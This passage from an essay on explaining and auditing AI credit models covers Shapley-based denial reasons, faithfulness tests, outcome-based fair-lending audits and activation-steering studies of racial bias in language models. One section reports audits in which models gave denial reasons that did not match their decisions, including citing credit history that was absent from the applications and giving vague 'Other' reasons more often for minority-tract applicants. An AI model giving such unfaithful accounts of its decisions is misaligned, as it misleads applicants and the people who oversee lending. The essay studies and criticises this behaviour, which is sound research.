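| Job first | 12 | 7 |
| Credit history first | 15 | 4 |
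| Average (Shapley value) | 13.5 | 5.5 |

Each row adds up to 19, so the method accounts for the whole gap. In the scorecard without the interaction, both orders give the same answer, and the Shapley values equal the simple shortfalls.

Shapley values divide a gap among the factors, but someone still has to choose the reference profile, and that choice affects the result. Against a profile with a = 4 and b = 5, the gap is 33 points, and each factor gets exactly 16.5.

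Nair and colleagues leave that decision to the lender, and their method works with any approved profile. They describe a common practice of using the best or nearly best value of every factor, but suggest that a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable. Another option is the approvable profile closest to the applicant, which shows the smallest changes that would have led to approval. That would be the most useful reference for the applicant, but it differs from person to person, and the lender might struggle to explain the differences.

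The calculation needs only the model's scores for mixtures of the two profiles, so black-box access is enough. Three factors give 2³ = 8 mixtures, but thirty give more than a billion. If the model combines factors only in pairs, the lender can handle each of the 435 pairs separately with four scores, or 1,740 in all. A lender that chooses a simpler model structure can therefore compute its reasons exactly instead of estimating them.

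Computing reasons for each refused applicant can also reveal faults that bulk testing misses. The hypothetical model Plus passed 3,000 tests because none of them triggered its rule against maternity pay combined with a large loan. But the notice duty leads the lender to test Plus's output for the first applicant refused under that rule. If the reference profile has no maternity pay and a smaller loan, the Shapley calculation will change both fields and show that together they explain the refusal. "Maternity pay" should then appear in the notice, where the applicant or a lawyer can see it.

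This only works if the software treats maternity pay as a separate factor. Lenders often need to group related fields so that the reasons make sense to applicants. If the lender has grouped maternity pay with other earnings, the notice will give "income" as the reason, which is true but hides the problem.

### When tests of faithfulness disagree

A lender also needs a way to check that the reasons it gives are faithful to the model. Researchers have proposed many tests for this, but Shanklin and colleagues show that different tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

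Two of the tests are sufficiency, which checks whether the named factors would produce the decision without the others, and comprehensiveness, which checks how much the model's score changes if the named factors are removed. For example, a model might add 10 risk points if an applicant has a bankruptcy, a court judgment or both, add 1 point for a late payment, and refuse anyone with 8 points or more. An applicant with all three would have 11 points and be refused.

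Suppose a notice may name only one reason. Bankruptcy does well on sufficiency because it produces 10 points by itself, but it fails on comprehensiveness because the court judgment keeps the total at 11 without it. The late payment produces only 1 point by itself, but removing it lowers the total to 10. A lender using sufficiency would therefore name the bankruptcy, while one using comprehensiveness would name the late payment, although hardly anyone would call that the reason for the refusal.

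Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are not measurement errors. Listing "bankruptcy" as a reason could mean that the bankruptcy was enough for a refusal, which is true here, or that the applicant would have got the loan without the bankruptcy, which is false. A list of factors doesn't specify which claim is meant. They conclude that whoever chooses a test has to justify the choice by the explanation's purpose.

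They then apply this to adverse action notices, using the Wells Fargo method as their example. They conclude fairly definitely that the reference should be tied to the standard for approval, preferably close to the pass mark, because a notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and the applicant needs to know where they fell short. The commentary's comparison with people at or slightly above the pass mark supports this choice. Nair and colleagues' method allows such a reference, but their illustration used the 75th percentile of every factor, which is a much stronger profile.

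Shanklin and colleagues leave open the question of interactions between factors. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each half of the combination, so a notice that gives two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet fixing either half of the combination would lower the log-odds by 4, more than fixing either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

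Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone would solve that case but fail in the bankruptcy case, where removing either the bankruptcy or the judgment alone changes nothing. Lenders could avoid some of the difficulty by combining factors that work together into a single reason, such as "short credit history combined with high credit use". The commentary's accuracy requirement doesn't seem to rule that out, though it would take more of the limited space on a notice.

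Even when a lender compares a refused applicant only with people who narrowly passed, the main reason for the refusal can depend on which of those people it chooses. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency (a long-overdue debt) who was using 53% of their available revolving credit. Delinquency contributed most to the gap between the applicant and a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. When the comparison was limited to those with delinquency histories more like the applicant's, revolving credit use contributed most, because this group used only 27% of its available credit on average. A rule that told lenders to compare applicants with people near the approval line would still let lenders choose which people to use.

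Sudjianto and Burakov also separate a factor's effect on the score from the information it adds about default. Suppose applicants with otherwise identical records have a 10% risk of default, and learning about one applicant's revolving credit raises that applicant's risk to 20%. The odds of default rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. If the applicant's missed payments already showed the same financial trouble, revolving credit might add almost no information, yet the model could still subtract many points for it. The notice must then name revolving credit, because the duty concerns what the model scored. Whether revolving credit should have been scored that way is a question of conceptual soundness.

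Post-hoc explanations can also be made misleading on purpose.

All eight tests that Shanklin and colleagues analyse in detail assess an explanation using the model's outputs for chosen inputs. The researchers acknowledge a stricter idea of faithfulness, under which the model's internal computation must run through the factors in the explanation. Regulation B probably doesn't require the stricter idea for a model with named fields. Whether income mattered depends largely on how the score responds when income changes, and a lender can test that without looking inside the model. Such tests are much harder to apply to a language model that reads letters and bank statements. A tester can delete a sentence, but the resulting text may be unlike anything the model normally processes, so its output may be poor evidence about the original decision.

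### An audit that compared reasons as well as decisions

A language model can also write its own reasons. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those reasons change with the racial make-up of an applicant's neighbourhood. The study started with mortgage applications that American lenders refused in 2023 and reported under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. All came from census tracts (small statistical areas) that were at least 50% Black, 50% Hispanic or 30% Asian.

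For each application, they found a mostly White tract in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. They presented the application twice, once with each tract's details. The applicant's income, debts, loan amount and loan-to-value ratio stayed the same, and only the tract's relative income and percentage of minority residents changed. This gave 8,373 matched pairs across five states. Four openly available models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, processed both versions under four sets of instructions, making 267,936 decisions. The model had to approve or deny each application and, if it denied, choose from nine standard reasons.

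With the basic instructions, three of the models denied the minority-tract versions clearly more often than the White-tract ones. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied about 55% of the Hispanic-tract versions and 34% of the White-tract ones. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had an average gap of just 0.6 points, so an audit of approval rates would have found very little wrong with it.

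Agarwal and colleagues then looked at the pairs in which a model had denied both versions. Mistral-7B gave significantly more reasons for the minority-tract version in 12 of the 15 combinations of state and group. For Hispanic tracts in New York, it gave 3.47 reasons on average, against 2.56 for the same applications in White tracts. It chose "Other" in 51.3% of the minority-tract denials there and in 7.7% of the White-tract ones. An applicant can dispute a figure for income or debt but not a reason given only as "Other". On the CFPB's sample form, a lender that chooses "Other" is supposed to specify the reason.

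Telling the models to be fair did not reliably help. An instruction to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut Llama-3.1-8B's average denial gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but asking it to act as a fair lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. With a general instruction to be unbiased and follow the law, minority-tract versions got "Other" significantly more often in 35 of 60 cases, up from 20.

The audit probably overstates the gaps a careful lender would see. Its prompts stated the tract's minority percentage, which a lender could leave out, and contained no credit scores or savings, so the models had little else to go on. The tracts' incomes were close but not identical. The models were also small, and the researchers did not use the chat format on which each model had been trained. The results are better evidence that a model's reasons can fail to match its decisions than of how large the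 gaps would be at a bank.

The researchers found all this without examining the models' weights or activations. They had the same access as an auditor who counts approvals, but they compared more of what the models produced. This supports output testing, because some bias that an aggregate metric misses is visible in other outputs, and checking them takes little work.

A language model's stated reasons are outputs too, and they don't necessarily show how the model decided. In this audit, the response format put the decision on the first line and the reasons on the second. The models generate each word using only the text before it, so the reasons could not have influenced the decision. Mistral-7B may process minority-tract applications differently in a way that seldom changes its decision, or it may reach the decision in the same way and differ only when it writes the reasons. Counting the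 reasons can't distinguish between these possibilities. In either case, a lender that copied the reasons into its notices would treat applicants unequally.

A lender can test some stated reasons from outside the model. If the stated reason is collateral, the lender can lower the loan-to-value ratio and see whether the probability of denial falls, although a second fault may mask the effect, as the court judgment did. Other reasons can be ruled out without a test. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of Llama adapted for finance, cited credit history in 52.6% of its denials for Black tracts in Georgia and 45.9% of those for the matched White tracts. The applications contained no credit history, so it cannot have been a factor "actually considered or scored" in either group.

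## Judging lenders by their outcomes

If a lender's stated reasons are unreliable, a regulator can look instead at who gets credit and what they pay for it. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022), a law professor at Columbia, argues that fair lending law still depends on checking what goes into a lender's decisions, that these checks fail for machine learning, and that regulators should test the results.

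### Why controlling the inputs fails

The simplest rule is to keep race, sex and other protected traits out of the model. In 2019 a man complained that his credit limit on the Apple Card was twenty times his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, replied that its algorithms had no information about a customer's gender.

Gillis argues that the other fields can contain much the same information. Using mortgage application records from Boston, Gillis tried to predict two protected traits from the remaining fields, marital status and whether the applicant was older than the area's median age. The predictions had an AUC of 0.84 for age and 0.90 for marital status. For age, AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen older applicant above a randomly chosen younger one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The records held mostly traditional loan data, and a lender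 that also had shopping histories could probably predict these traits more accurately.

Removing proxies as well doesn't solve the problem, because there is no agreed definition of a proxy. Gillis could predict race more accurately from ordinary credit fields than from postcodes, the standard example of a proxy. Postcodes can also help predict default, for example by reflecting local swings in house prices. A regulator could allow only an approved list of fields, but that would make predictions less accurate and exclude people with no formal credit history, who are disproportionately from racial minorities.

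Leaving race out can even widen the gap between groups. Gillis shows this with a simulation, and a simpler invented example works the same way. Suppose 900 people from a majority group and 100 from a minority apply for loans. In each group, half the people have a 4% risk of default and half have a 12% risk. The lender can't see anyone's risk, but it knows who went to college. In the majority group, all the low-risk people went to college and none of the high-risk people did. In the minority group, discrimination in admissions kept out half of the low-risk people.

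The 450 majority applicants who didn't go to college all have a 12% risk, which makes 54 expected defaults. Of the 75 minority applicants who didn't go to college, 25 have a 4% risk and 50 have a 12% risk, which makes 7 expected defaults. A model that doesn't use race pools the two groups and estimates a risk of 61/525, or 11.6%, for everyone in them. The minority applicants' average risk is 7/75, or 9.3%. A model that used race would charge them less, but it would probably be illegal.

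Gillis concludes that once regulators can't usefully check inputs, testing outcomes is the only option. That doesn't quite follow. If regulators can learn little from a list of inputs about how a model uses them, they have a reason to examine the model itself. Gillis objects that the interactions between variables are too complex for a person to identify by eye. That was a fair description in 2022, but better tools for examining models could make those interactions easier to identify.

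### How an outcome test works

Gillis's test has three stages and requires only black-box access. The lender first settles its inputs and algorithm. The regulator then runs the resulting pricing rule on a set of hypothetical borrowers, which it can keep secret so that the lender can't prepare for them. Finally, the regulator examines the prices and decides whether the differences between groups amount to discrimination.

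Judging a lender by its outcomes usually starts with an approval-rate ratio, the lending version of the impact ratio in New York City's hiring audits. The ratio usually divides each group's approval rate by that of a fixed reference group, such as White applicants. If a lender approves 600 of 1,000 White applicants and 420 of 1,000 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.42/0.60, or 0.70.

That figure doesn't establish discrimination. Suppose the lender approves 80% of applicants with high credit scores and 30% of those with low scores, whatever their race. If 600 of 1,000 White applicants and 240 of 1,000 Black applicants have high scores, the lender will approve 600 White applicants and 420 Black applicants. The ratio of the Black approval rate to the White approval rate is 0.70 overall but 1.00 within each score band.

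Whether the lender has done anything wrong then depends on whether credit scores are a fair reason to treat people differently. Gillis points out that the scores can count mortgage payments but not rent, which disadvantages groups that rent more. Who counts as "similarly situated" is therefore a moral and legal choice that can't be settled with data. An advantage of the test is that the regulator must make this choice openly.

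A regulator can also compare a new model with the method it replaces. Because lenders work with data from an unequal society, this test checks only whether the new model makes matters worse. That standard can be too low: if the old method had a ratio of 0.60, a model with a ratio of 0.65 would pass, even if the lender could easily have built one with a ratio of 0.80. Gillis suggests raising the baseline over time.

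### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A ban on disparate impact doesn't require equal approval rates. Traditionally, once someone shows that a lender's practice causes a disparity, the lender can defend the practice by proving that it serves a legitimate business need. That defence is weaker if another model would have met the same need with a smaller disparity, so lenders have a reason to search for such a model.

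The basic method is to drop one input, retrain the model and see what changes. A more thorough lender builds thousands of models with different inputs and settings, then picks the fairest of those that are nearly as accurate as the original. Which model it picks can depend heavily on how much accuracy it is willing to give up, as an invented example shows.

| Model | AUC | Loss of accuracy | Approval-rate ratio |
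|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.750 | None | 0.70 |
| Without "years at address" | 0.746 | 0.5% | 0.76 |
| Retrained with different settings | 0.737 | 1.7% | 0.84 |

A lender that accepts no loss of accuracy keeps its current model, which approves 600 of every 1,000 White applicants and 420 of every 1,000 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. If the lender accepts a 1% loss of accuracy, it can raise that ratio to 0.76, and with a 2% loss it can reach 0.84. At 0.84, if it still approves 600 of every 1,000 White applicants, it approves 504 of every 1,000 Black applicants.

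For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how lenders handle these choices. Some lenders searched thousands of models and tolerated a 1–2% loss in performance, but most participants described dropping one input at a time, which several of them thought useless for complex models. Some lenders accepted no loss at all. One vendor had heard modellers argue that "a .000001 change in the AUC is meaningfully different". Another complained, reasonably, that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, yet refuse to give up that much to reduce a disparity.

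Lenders also worry that using race to fix a disparity could count as disparate treatment. Many therefore keep demographic data, and sometimes the test results, away from the people who build the models. One engineer said that builders were told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another lender gave its builders an automatic bias estimator but limited how many times they could run it, because with enough runs they could work out the demographic data.

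Supervision was the main reason lenders did this work. American employment regulators mainly wait for someone to complain, but financial regulators can send examiners to a lender that nobody has accused of anything. Participants said they worried more about those examinations than about lawsuits. A lawyer at one lender said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review".

But regulators never specified which measure to use or how much accuracy to give up, which let ambitious lenders experiment and others do very little. One lawyer's firm often skipped statistical tests for models that used ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could justify those models. An engineer said testing mostly covered race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law also protects other traits. The interviews didn't include small lenders or state regulators, and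 interviewees may have described their own employers favorably. Even so, Black and colleagues found that lenders covered by these laws routinely test for discrimination, which other companies often don't do.

### An audit based on profits

Approval-rate ratios can't separate discrimination from differences in risk. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies a large American fintech platform whose software approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. It uses a test that comes closer to separating the two, based on an idea from the economist Gary Becker. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. If loans to one group earn more, the lender has probably been overcharging that group for its risk.

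For example, suppose a lender charges everyone 15% on one-year loans of $1,000, and borrowers who default repay nothing. If 5% of one group default, the lender collects an average of 0.95 × $1,150 = $1,092.50 per loan, a return of about 9.3%. If 7% of another group default, the return is about 7.0%. The lender has therefore charged the first group more relative to its risk than the second.

Comparing default rates alone would be misleading. A lender might estimate every applicant's risk of default perfectly and refuse everyone whose risk is above 10%. If most approved borrowers in one group have risks near 3% and most in another have risks near 8%, their default rates will differ even though the lender applied the same rule to both. If the lender priced each loan to match its risk, its returns from the two groups would still be similar.

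Coots and colleagues studied the actual monthly repayments on 79,251 three-year loans from 2019. For each group of borrowers, they calculated the internal rate of return, the annual interest rate at which the repayments are worth exactly the amount lent. Loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8%, while loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%. Loans to men returned 8.3%, and loans to women 9.1%. Relative to their risk, Black borrowers and men got favourable prices, and women paid too much.

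The researchers then checked other explanations for the gaps. If the lender were cautious and wanted higher returns from riskier borrowers, the pattern should have been the opposite, because its own profit targets were higher for Black borrowers and for men. The researchers also tested whether the gaps arose because some groups shop around more and accept only good offers. They used 125,345 later applications to estimate the returns if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested, and the gaps remained.

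The most likely cause was that the lender's model misjudged risk. The lender withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained a substitute model on the same input variables. The substitute underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. The lender's actual prices were consistent with these errors, since at any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

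Adding race and gender to the substitute model corrected the errors. The change would also have cut approvals of Black applicants by 3 percentage points, raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points, and raised approvals of women by 1.5 points. Coots and colleagues note that current law would forbid such a model. The lender can therefore obey the ban on using protected traits and still charge women more than their risk justifies.

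The auditors had every input variable and every repayment, but they couldn't query the model, so in that respect they had less than black-box access. They also lacked the model's risk scores, which are outputs and would have made the diagnosis more certain. The model's weights would probably have added little. If the model misjudged women because the permitted data lacked something relevant, inspecting its calculations would not have revealed what was missing.

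The test covers only people who got loans, so a lender could refuse some minority applicants for no good reason, correctly price the loans it made, and still pass. The hypothetical model Plus, which refuses some applicants with maternity pay, would pass too. The 2019 loans also ran through the pandemic, which may have affected some groups' repayments more than others'.

### Apple Card and Upstart

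New York's Department of Financial Services investigated the Apple Card complaint. It reviewed the bank's records and data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state, and reported in March 2021 that it had found no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women.

Inspecting the model's internals might have shown whether it relied on a proxy for sex, which Goldman's reply did not rule out. If the department's statistics were sound, any such reliance made little difference to the terms women received as a group, though it could still have affected a particular woman. The bank would have to examine both applications to explain one couple's credit limits, because statistics on 400,000 people can't explain them.

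Upstart, an online lending company, uses machine learning and unconventional data to assess borrowers. In 2017 the CFPB sent it a "no-action letter", a statement that the agency did not intend to act against it over the matters the letter covered. In return, Upstart tested its model against a hypothetical one that used traditional data and no machine learning. The CFPB reported in 2019 that Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants and that its average interest rates on approved loans were 16% lower.

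This was the comparison with a baseline that Gillis recommends, and a second letter in 2020 required Upstart to keep reporting the model's accuracy by group and its effect on access to credit. But the published figures came from Upstart's own analysis. Someone with black-box access could have repeated the comparison, which would have been a more useful check than inspecting the model's internals.

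The law firm Relman Colfax also reviewed Upstart's lending as an independent monitor, under an agreement between the company and two advocacy groups. By its final report in 2024, the monitor and Upstart had reached an impasse over how to judge whether a less discriminatory model was accurate enough to adopt. They disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should give up to narrow approval gaps. Both are measures of a model's outputs, so looking inside the two models wouldn't have settled the disagreement.

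### What remains of disparate impact

Lenders run these tests largely because the law has treated unjustified disparities as discrimination. The federal regulator no longer treats them that way for most consumer credit. Regulation B had included an "effects test" since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by NCLC, a consumer group that opposes the change. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement.

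The CFPB proposed to do so that November. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the CFPB. The agency's main argument rests on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits. The CFPB concluded that this phrase does not refer to an action's effects, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026).

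Black and colleagues point out that the rule doesn't settle what the Act itself prohibits, and that courts have consistently read the Act to cover disparate impact. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and an association of community development groups challenged the rule in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

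The Fair Housing Act separately protects mortgage borrowers, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. That protection doesn't extend to credit cards and most personal loans, the products in all three investigations. States can also act, and New Jersey has its own disparate impact rule, though the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the association's argument that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices.

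Private lawsuits probably won't replace federal supervision, since lenders worry about them less. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing when the law doesn't require it could add to a firm's legal risk. Before it changed the rule, the CFPB had said it would not pursue bias cases based solely on statistics. Lenders now have less reason to run the tests described here, though they can still run all of them.

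### Objections to relying on outcomes

Outside mortgages, lenders generally don't know their applicants' race. They estimate it, usually from surnames and addresses, and mistakes tend to make disparities look smaller. If the estimates put a random 20% of each group into the other, the lender with approval rates of 60% and 42% would appear to have rates of 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 42 = 56.4% and 0.8 × 42 + 0.2 × 60 = 45.6%, raising the ratio from 0.70 to 0.81. Gillis's test can avoid this problem, since a regulator that supplies its own borrowers can use records that include race. Inspecting a model's internals wouldn't avoid it, because a researcher also needs examples with known or assumed race to find out how a network represents race.

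Judging a lender by its outcomes can also take too long to protect borrowers. Nobody could have measured the full returns on the fintech lender's 2019 loans until 2022, and by then the women among its borrowers had already overpaid. Gillis replies that an automated lender has a complete pricing rule before it makes its first loan, so a regulator can test the rule in advance. A regulator can find gaps in approvals and prices this way, but a profit-based test on a new type of loan needs a record of repayments.

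Group averages can also hide what happens to individuals. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) describes two otherwise similar applicants whom a lender has refused. One needs another $200 of income to qualify and the other needs another $400. If refused women more often need the larger increase, it is harder for them to qualify later, even when men and women are approved at equal rates. In the mortgage data studied, refused women did need to improve their applications more than refused men, including under models that met standard fairness measures.

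A defender of outcome testing can reply that this calls for a better outcome test. An auditor could measure an applicant's distance from approval by changing their income until the decision flips. The denial-reason audit likewise used outputs to find unequal treatment that approval rates didn't show. Better tests work for harms that someone has thought to measure, but they don't help with a rare combination of inputs that nobody has tried.

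The hardest objection comes from the ban on disparate treatment, which Regulation B keeps, because equal results don't prove that the reasons behind them were lawful. Suppose a model subtracts points from applicants whose purchases suggest that they are women, and adds points for a long record of paying rent on time. If more women than men have such a record, the two effects could cancel out, leaving women and men with the same average terms. A woman without the rent record would still lose points for her sex. (It is less clear whether a court would call this disparate treatment if nobody at the lender intended it.)

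Gillis proposes comparing people who are alike in every legitimate respect. A tester who compared women and men with the same rent record would find the gap, but would first have to think of comparing rent records. Gillis calls this comparison "second-best", for use when nobody can establish directly whether a protected trait influenced the decision. That influence matters more now that the CFPB has removed the effects test, but it is the hardest thing to establish from outcomes. Tripathy and Buckmann tried to test for it directly in their mortgage experiment.

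## A mortgage experiment with equal decisions and unequal internals

A language model that treats applicants alike may have no information about their race, or it may have the information and not use it. Auditing its decisions can't show which is true. Tripathy and Buckmann therefore combined an output audit with measurements of the model's activations, then altered the activations to see whether the decisions changed. In their preliminary draft of May 2026, they conclude that equal decisions can hide a racial bias capable of reversing them. They make a good case that the model encodes something about race, but a weaker case that this matters for lending.

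### Equal decisions

The experiment used 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name. One name came from a list of 15 associated with Black Americans, and the other came from a list of 15 associated with White Americans.

Gemma-3-12B approved 409 of the White-name applications (27.27%) and 407 of the Black-name ones (27.13%). It approved more applicants as credit scores rose, so its decisions weren't random. In 22 pairs, it approved only one of the two applications, the White-name one in 12 pairs and the Black-name one in 10.

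If race made no difference, each of those 22 pairs would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 10 would then occur 83% of the time, which is the p-value of 0.83 in the draft. The sample is also large enough to rule out a big gap. The standard error of the difference is √22/1,500, or 0.31 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 points in favour of the Black-name applications to 0.7 points in favour of the White-name ones.

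Race could still have an effect too weak to change many decisions even when approval rates are equal, so Tripathy and Buckmann also compared the margin M, the gap between the model's scores for A and B. They found no meaningful difference by race at any credit score. This is better evidence than the approval rates because the margin can reveal a small effect even for applicants far from the approval line.

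The draft gives too little attention to the 22 pairs in which changing the name alone changed the decision. They make up 1.5% of the pairs, so a lender with a million similar applicants could have about 15,000 whose outcome depended on their name, even though its approval rates looked equal. Race may not be the cause, since swapping one White-associated name for another might flip just as many borderline cases. An auditor with black-box access could test this by counting those flips too.

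### The difference between the activations

The researchers then compared the model's activations at the last token of each application, where it produces its answer. At each layer these activations form a list of 3,840 numbers, written h. Subtracting the White-name list from the Black-name list in every pair, and averaging over all N pairs, gives the mean difference vector:

μ = (1/N) × Σ (h_Black − h_White).

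The paired applications differ only in the names, so anything left in μ comes from them. The length of μ was close to 0 in the first layer, rose steadily to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, and fell to about 8 in the last.

As a placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann also made pairs in which both names came from the same racial group. The resulting vectors were much shorter, even relative to the size of the activations. This suggests that the model distinguishes the two groups of names, though averaging may explain part of the difference in length. When both names in a pair are drawn at random from one list, their differences tend to cancel out, however differently the model processes each name. Names can also signal age and social class, so μ may not reflect race alone.

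The draft interprets the growth of μ as the model amplifying a racial signal, and its fall at the end as a final safeguard suppressing that signal. Both interpretations are doubtful.

*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) points out that the residual stream's length increases from layer to layer because each layer adds its results to the stream. A difference between two applications can therefore grow simply because everything else is growing. Tripathy and Buckmann report that μ was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46. If those rounded figures are close to the exact values, the difference grew about as fast as the rest of the stream between those layers.

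The fall from 1,200 to 8 at the end may come from the software. The experiment used Hugging Face Transformers, a standard library for running language models. According to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), the library's code for Llama and Qwen2 models rescales the last layer's activations with a final normalisation before returning them, but returns the earlier layers' activations without it. If the Gemma-3 code does the same, the two numbers are on different scales and can't be compared directly.

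Another measurement in the draft is evidence against a safeguard. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths, was close to 1 for paired applications at every layer but dipped somewhat in the last. A safeguard that removed the racial difference should have made the paired applications more alike in that layer.

### Steering the decisions

A measurable difference may have no effect on decisions, so the next experiment used activation steering. The researchers took 100 of the pairs and added a multiple of μ to the activations at one layer:

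h′ = h + d × α × μ.

The direction d is +1 for a push toward the Black-name average and −1 for a push toward the White-name average. The multiplier α went up to 40.

| Original decision | Push toward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| White name, approved (32 applications) | Black-name average | At layers 18 to 24, a multiplier of 40 turned almost all into denials |
| Black name, approved (31) | White-name average | Unclear from the draft |
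| White name, denied (68) | Black-name average | No significant change |
| Black name, denied (69) | White-name average | Little effect |

Tripathy and Buckmann see this asymmetry as a bias that runs in one direction and that no audit of outputs could reveal. That conclusion depends a good deal on the unclear case. Their design lists the Black-name approvals as decisions that might turn into denials, but for what seems to be the same case, their results report denials that did not turn into approvals. If pushing approved Black-name applications toward the White-name average also produced denials, the likely explanation would be that any large push disrupts the model and makes it answer B.

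Steering had little effect in the early layers or in the late ones, where μ was longest. To test whether the late-layer difference was noise, the researchers took μ from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46 and added it at layer 24. With the vector from layer 46, a multiplier of only 10 turned all 32 approvals into denials. The vectors from layers 44 and 46 flipped more decisions than layer 24's own vector did at the same multiplier. Vectors from the same-race pairs flipped far fewer decisions. The researchers infer that the late layers still carry a signal relevant to the decision, but that the model has learned not to use it by that stage.

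Like Gemma-3, Qwen2.5-14B made equal decisions and had a growing internal difference between the two groups, but steering worked best in later layers and on the opposite group, applications with Black-associated names. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced no reliable flips. At the layers most sensitive to steering, the combined probability of answering A or B fell below half, so the model would usually have answered with something else if it had not been restricted to those two letters. With that restriction, even a badly disrupted model returns what looks like a lending decision.

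The last internal test used sparse autoencoders at four layers of Gemma-3. The features that differed most between the two groups of applications had no recognisable connection to race. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that information about race may be spread over many features, or that autoencoders with about 16,000 features are too small to isolate it. The first explanation fits a result from *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, in which Nguyen and Tan (2025) corrected a much smaller Gemma model's bias best when they treated race as a set of 500 directions out of 2,048. An examiner who relied on named features would have found nothing about race in Gemma-3, even though steering would have led the same examiner to report a serious problem.

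### Encoded, usable and used

Information is encoded in a model if someone can recover it from the activations. It is usable if changing the activations that carry it can change the decision. It is used if it affects the decision when nobody alters the activations. Encoding alone is not a fault, since a language model that can begin a letter with "Dear Ms Kowalski" must encode something about what names imply.

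Steering can show that information is usable. The paired audit is better evidence about use, and it suggests that Gemma-3 makes very little use of race in this task. The definition of μ makes the point precisely:

average of (h_White + μ) = average of h_Black.

A push with a multiplier of 1 therefore moves the average White-name application to where the average Black-name application already is, and the model approves both groups at the same rate. The near-total reversals came with a multiplier of 40, or 10 for the vector from layer 46. At layer 24, μ is about 1% of the size of the activations, so a multiplier of 40 gives a push about 40% as large as the activations. Individual names may differ by more than the average, but a push of that size probably takes the model far from any state that a change of name would produce.

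A large push can still be informative if equally large pushes in other directions do not change the decisions. The draft does not report that the vectors were matched in length, and this omission weakens two of its main results.

The difference between layers may come only from the length of the vectors. Suppose μ has a length of 300 at layer 24 (an invented figure) and 1,200 at layer 46. With a multiplier of 10, layer 24's own vector moves the activations by 3,000 and the vector from layer 46 moves them by 12,000. Layer 24's own vector needs a multiplier of 40 to move them as far, and at 40 it flipped almost every approval. On these numbers, the vector from layer 46 would have a larger effect at the same multiplier only because it is longer. It would still be notable that a direction from layer 46 works at layer 24, but only if a random direction of the same length does not.

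The placebo steering test has the same weakness. If a same-race vector is a fifth as long as μ, a multiplier of 40 produces only as large a shift as μ does with a multiplier of 8, and the vector could flip fewer decisions for that reason alone. Rescaling all the vectors to one length, and adding random vectors of that length, would make the comparison fair. Random directions are a common control in this kind of research. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), for example, compares the effects of its bias directions with those of random ones.

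The asymmetry may also have a simpler cause. Whether a decision flips depends on how far the push moves the margin and how far the application started from the line. Suppose a push toward the Black-name average lowers every margin by 3 and the opposite push raises every margin by 3. Approved applications with margins between 0 and 2 would all become denials, while denied applications with margins around −6 would all stay denied. The flips would all go one way even though both pushes moved the margins by the same amount. Gemma-3 denied more than two-thirds of the applications, so many of the denials may have been far from the line. Reporting the change in margin instead of the flips would show whether the pushes differ in strength.

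Lopsided results also occur for directions that aren't about race. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, steered models along a direction for expertise, which they found by comparing sentences from self-described experts and novices. Without steering, Gemma-2-9B recommended hiring 78.4% of candidates. Steering toward expertise left that rate unchanged, while steering away from expertise lowered the rate to 52.7%.

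A one-way pattern is more convincing when it appears without intervention. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that image-processing models internally associated occupations such as florist and nurse with women, but often answered "male" when forced to choose. They never answered "female" for occupations they internally associated with men.

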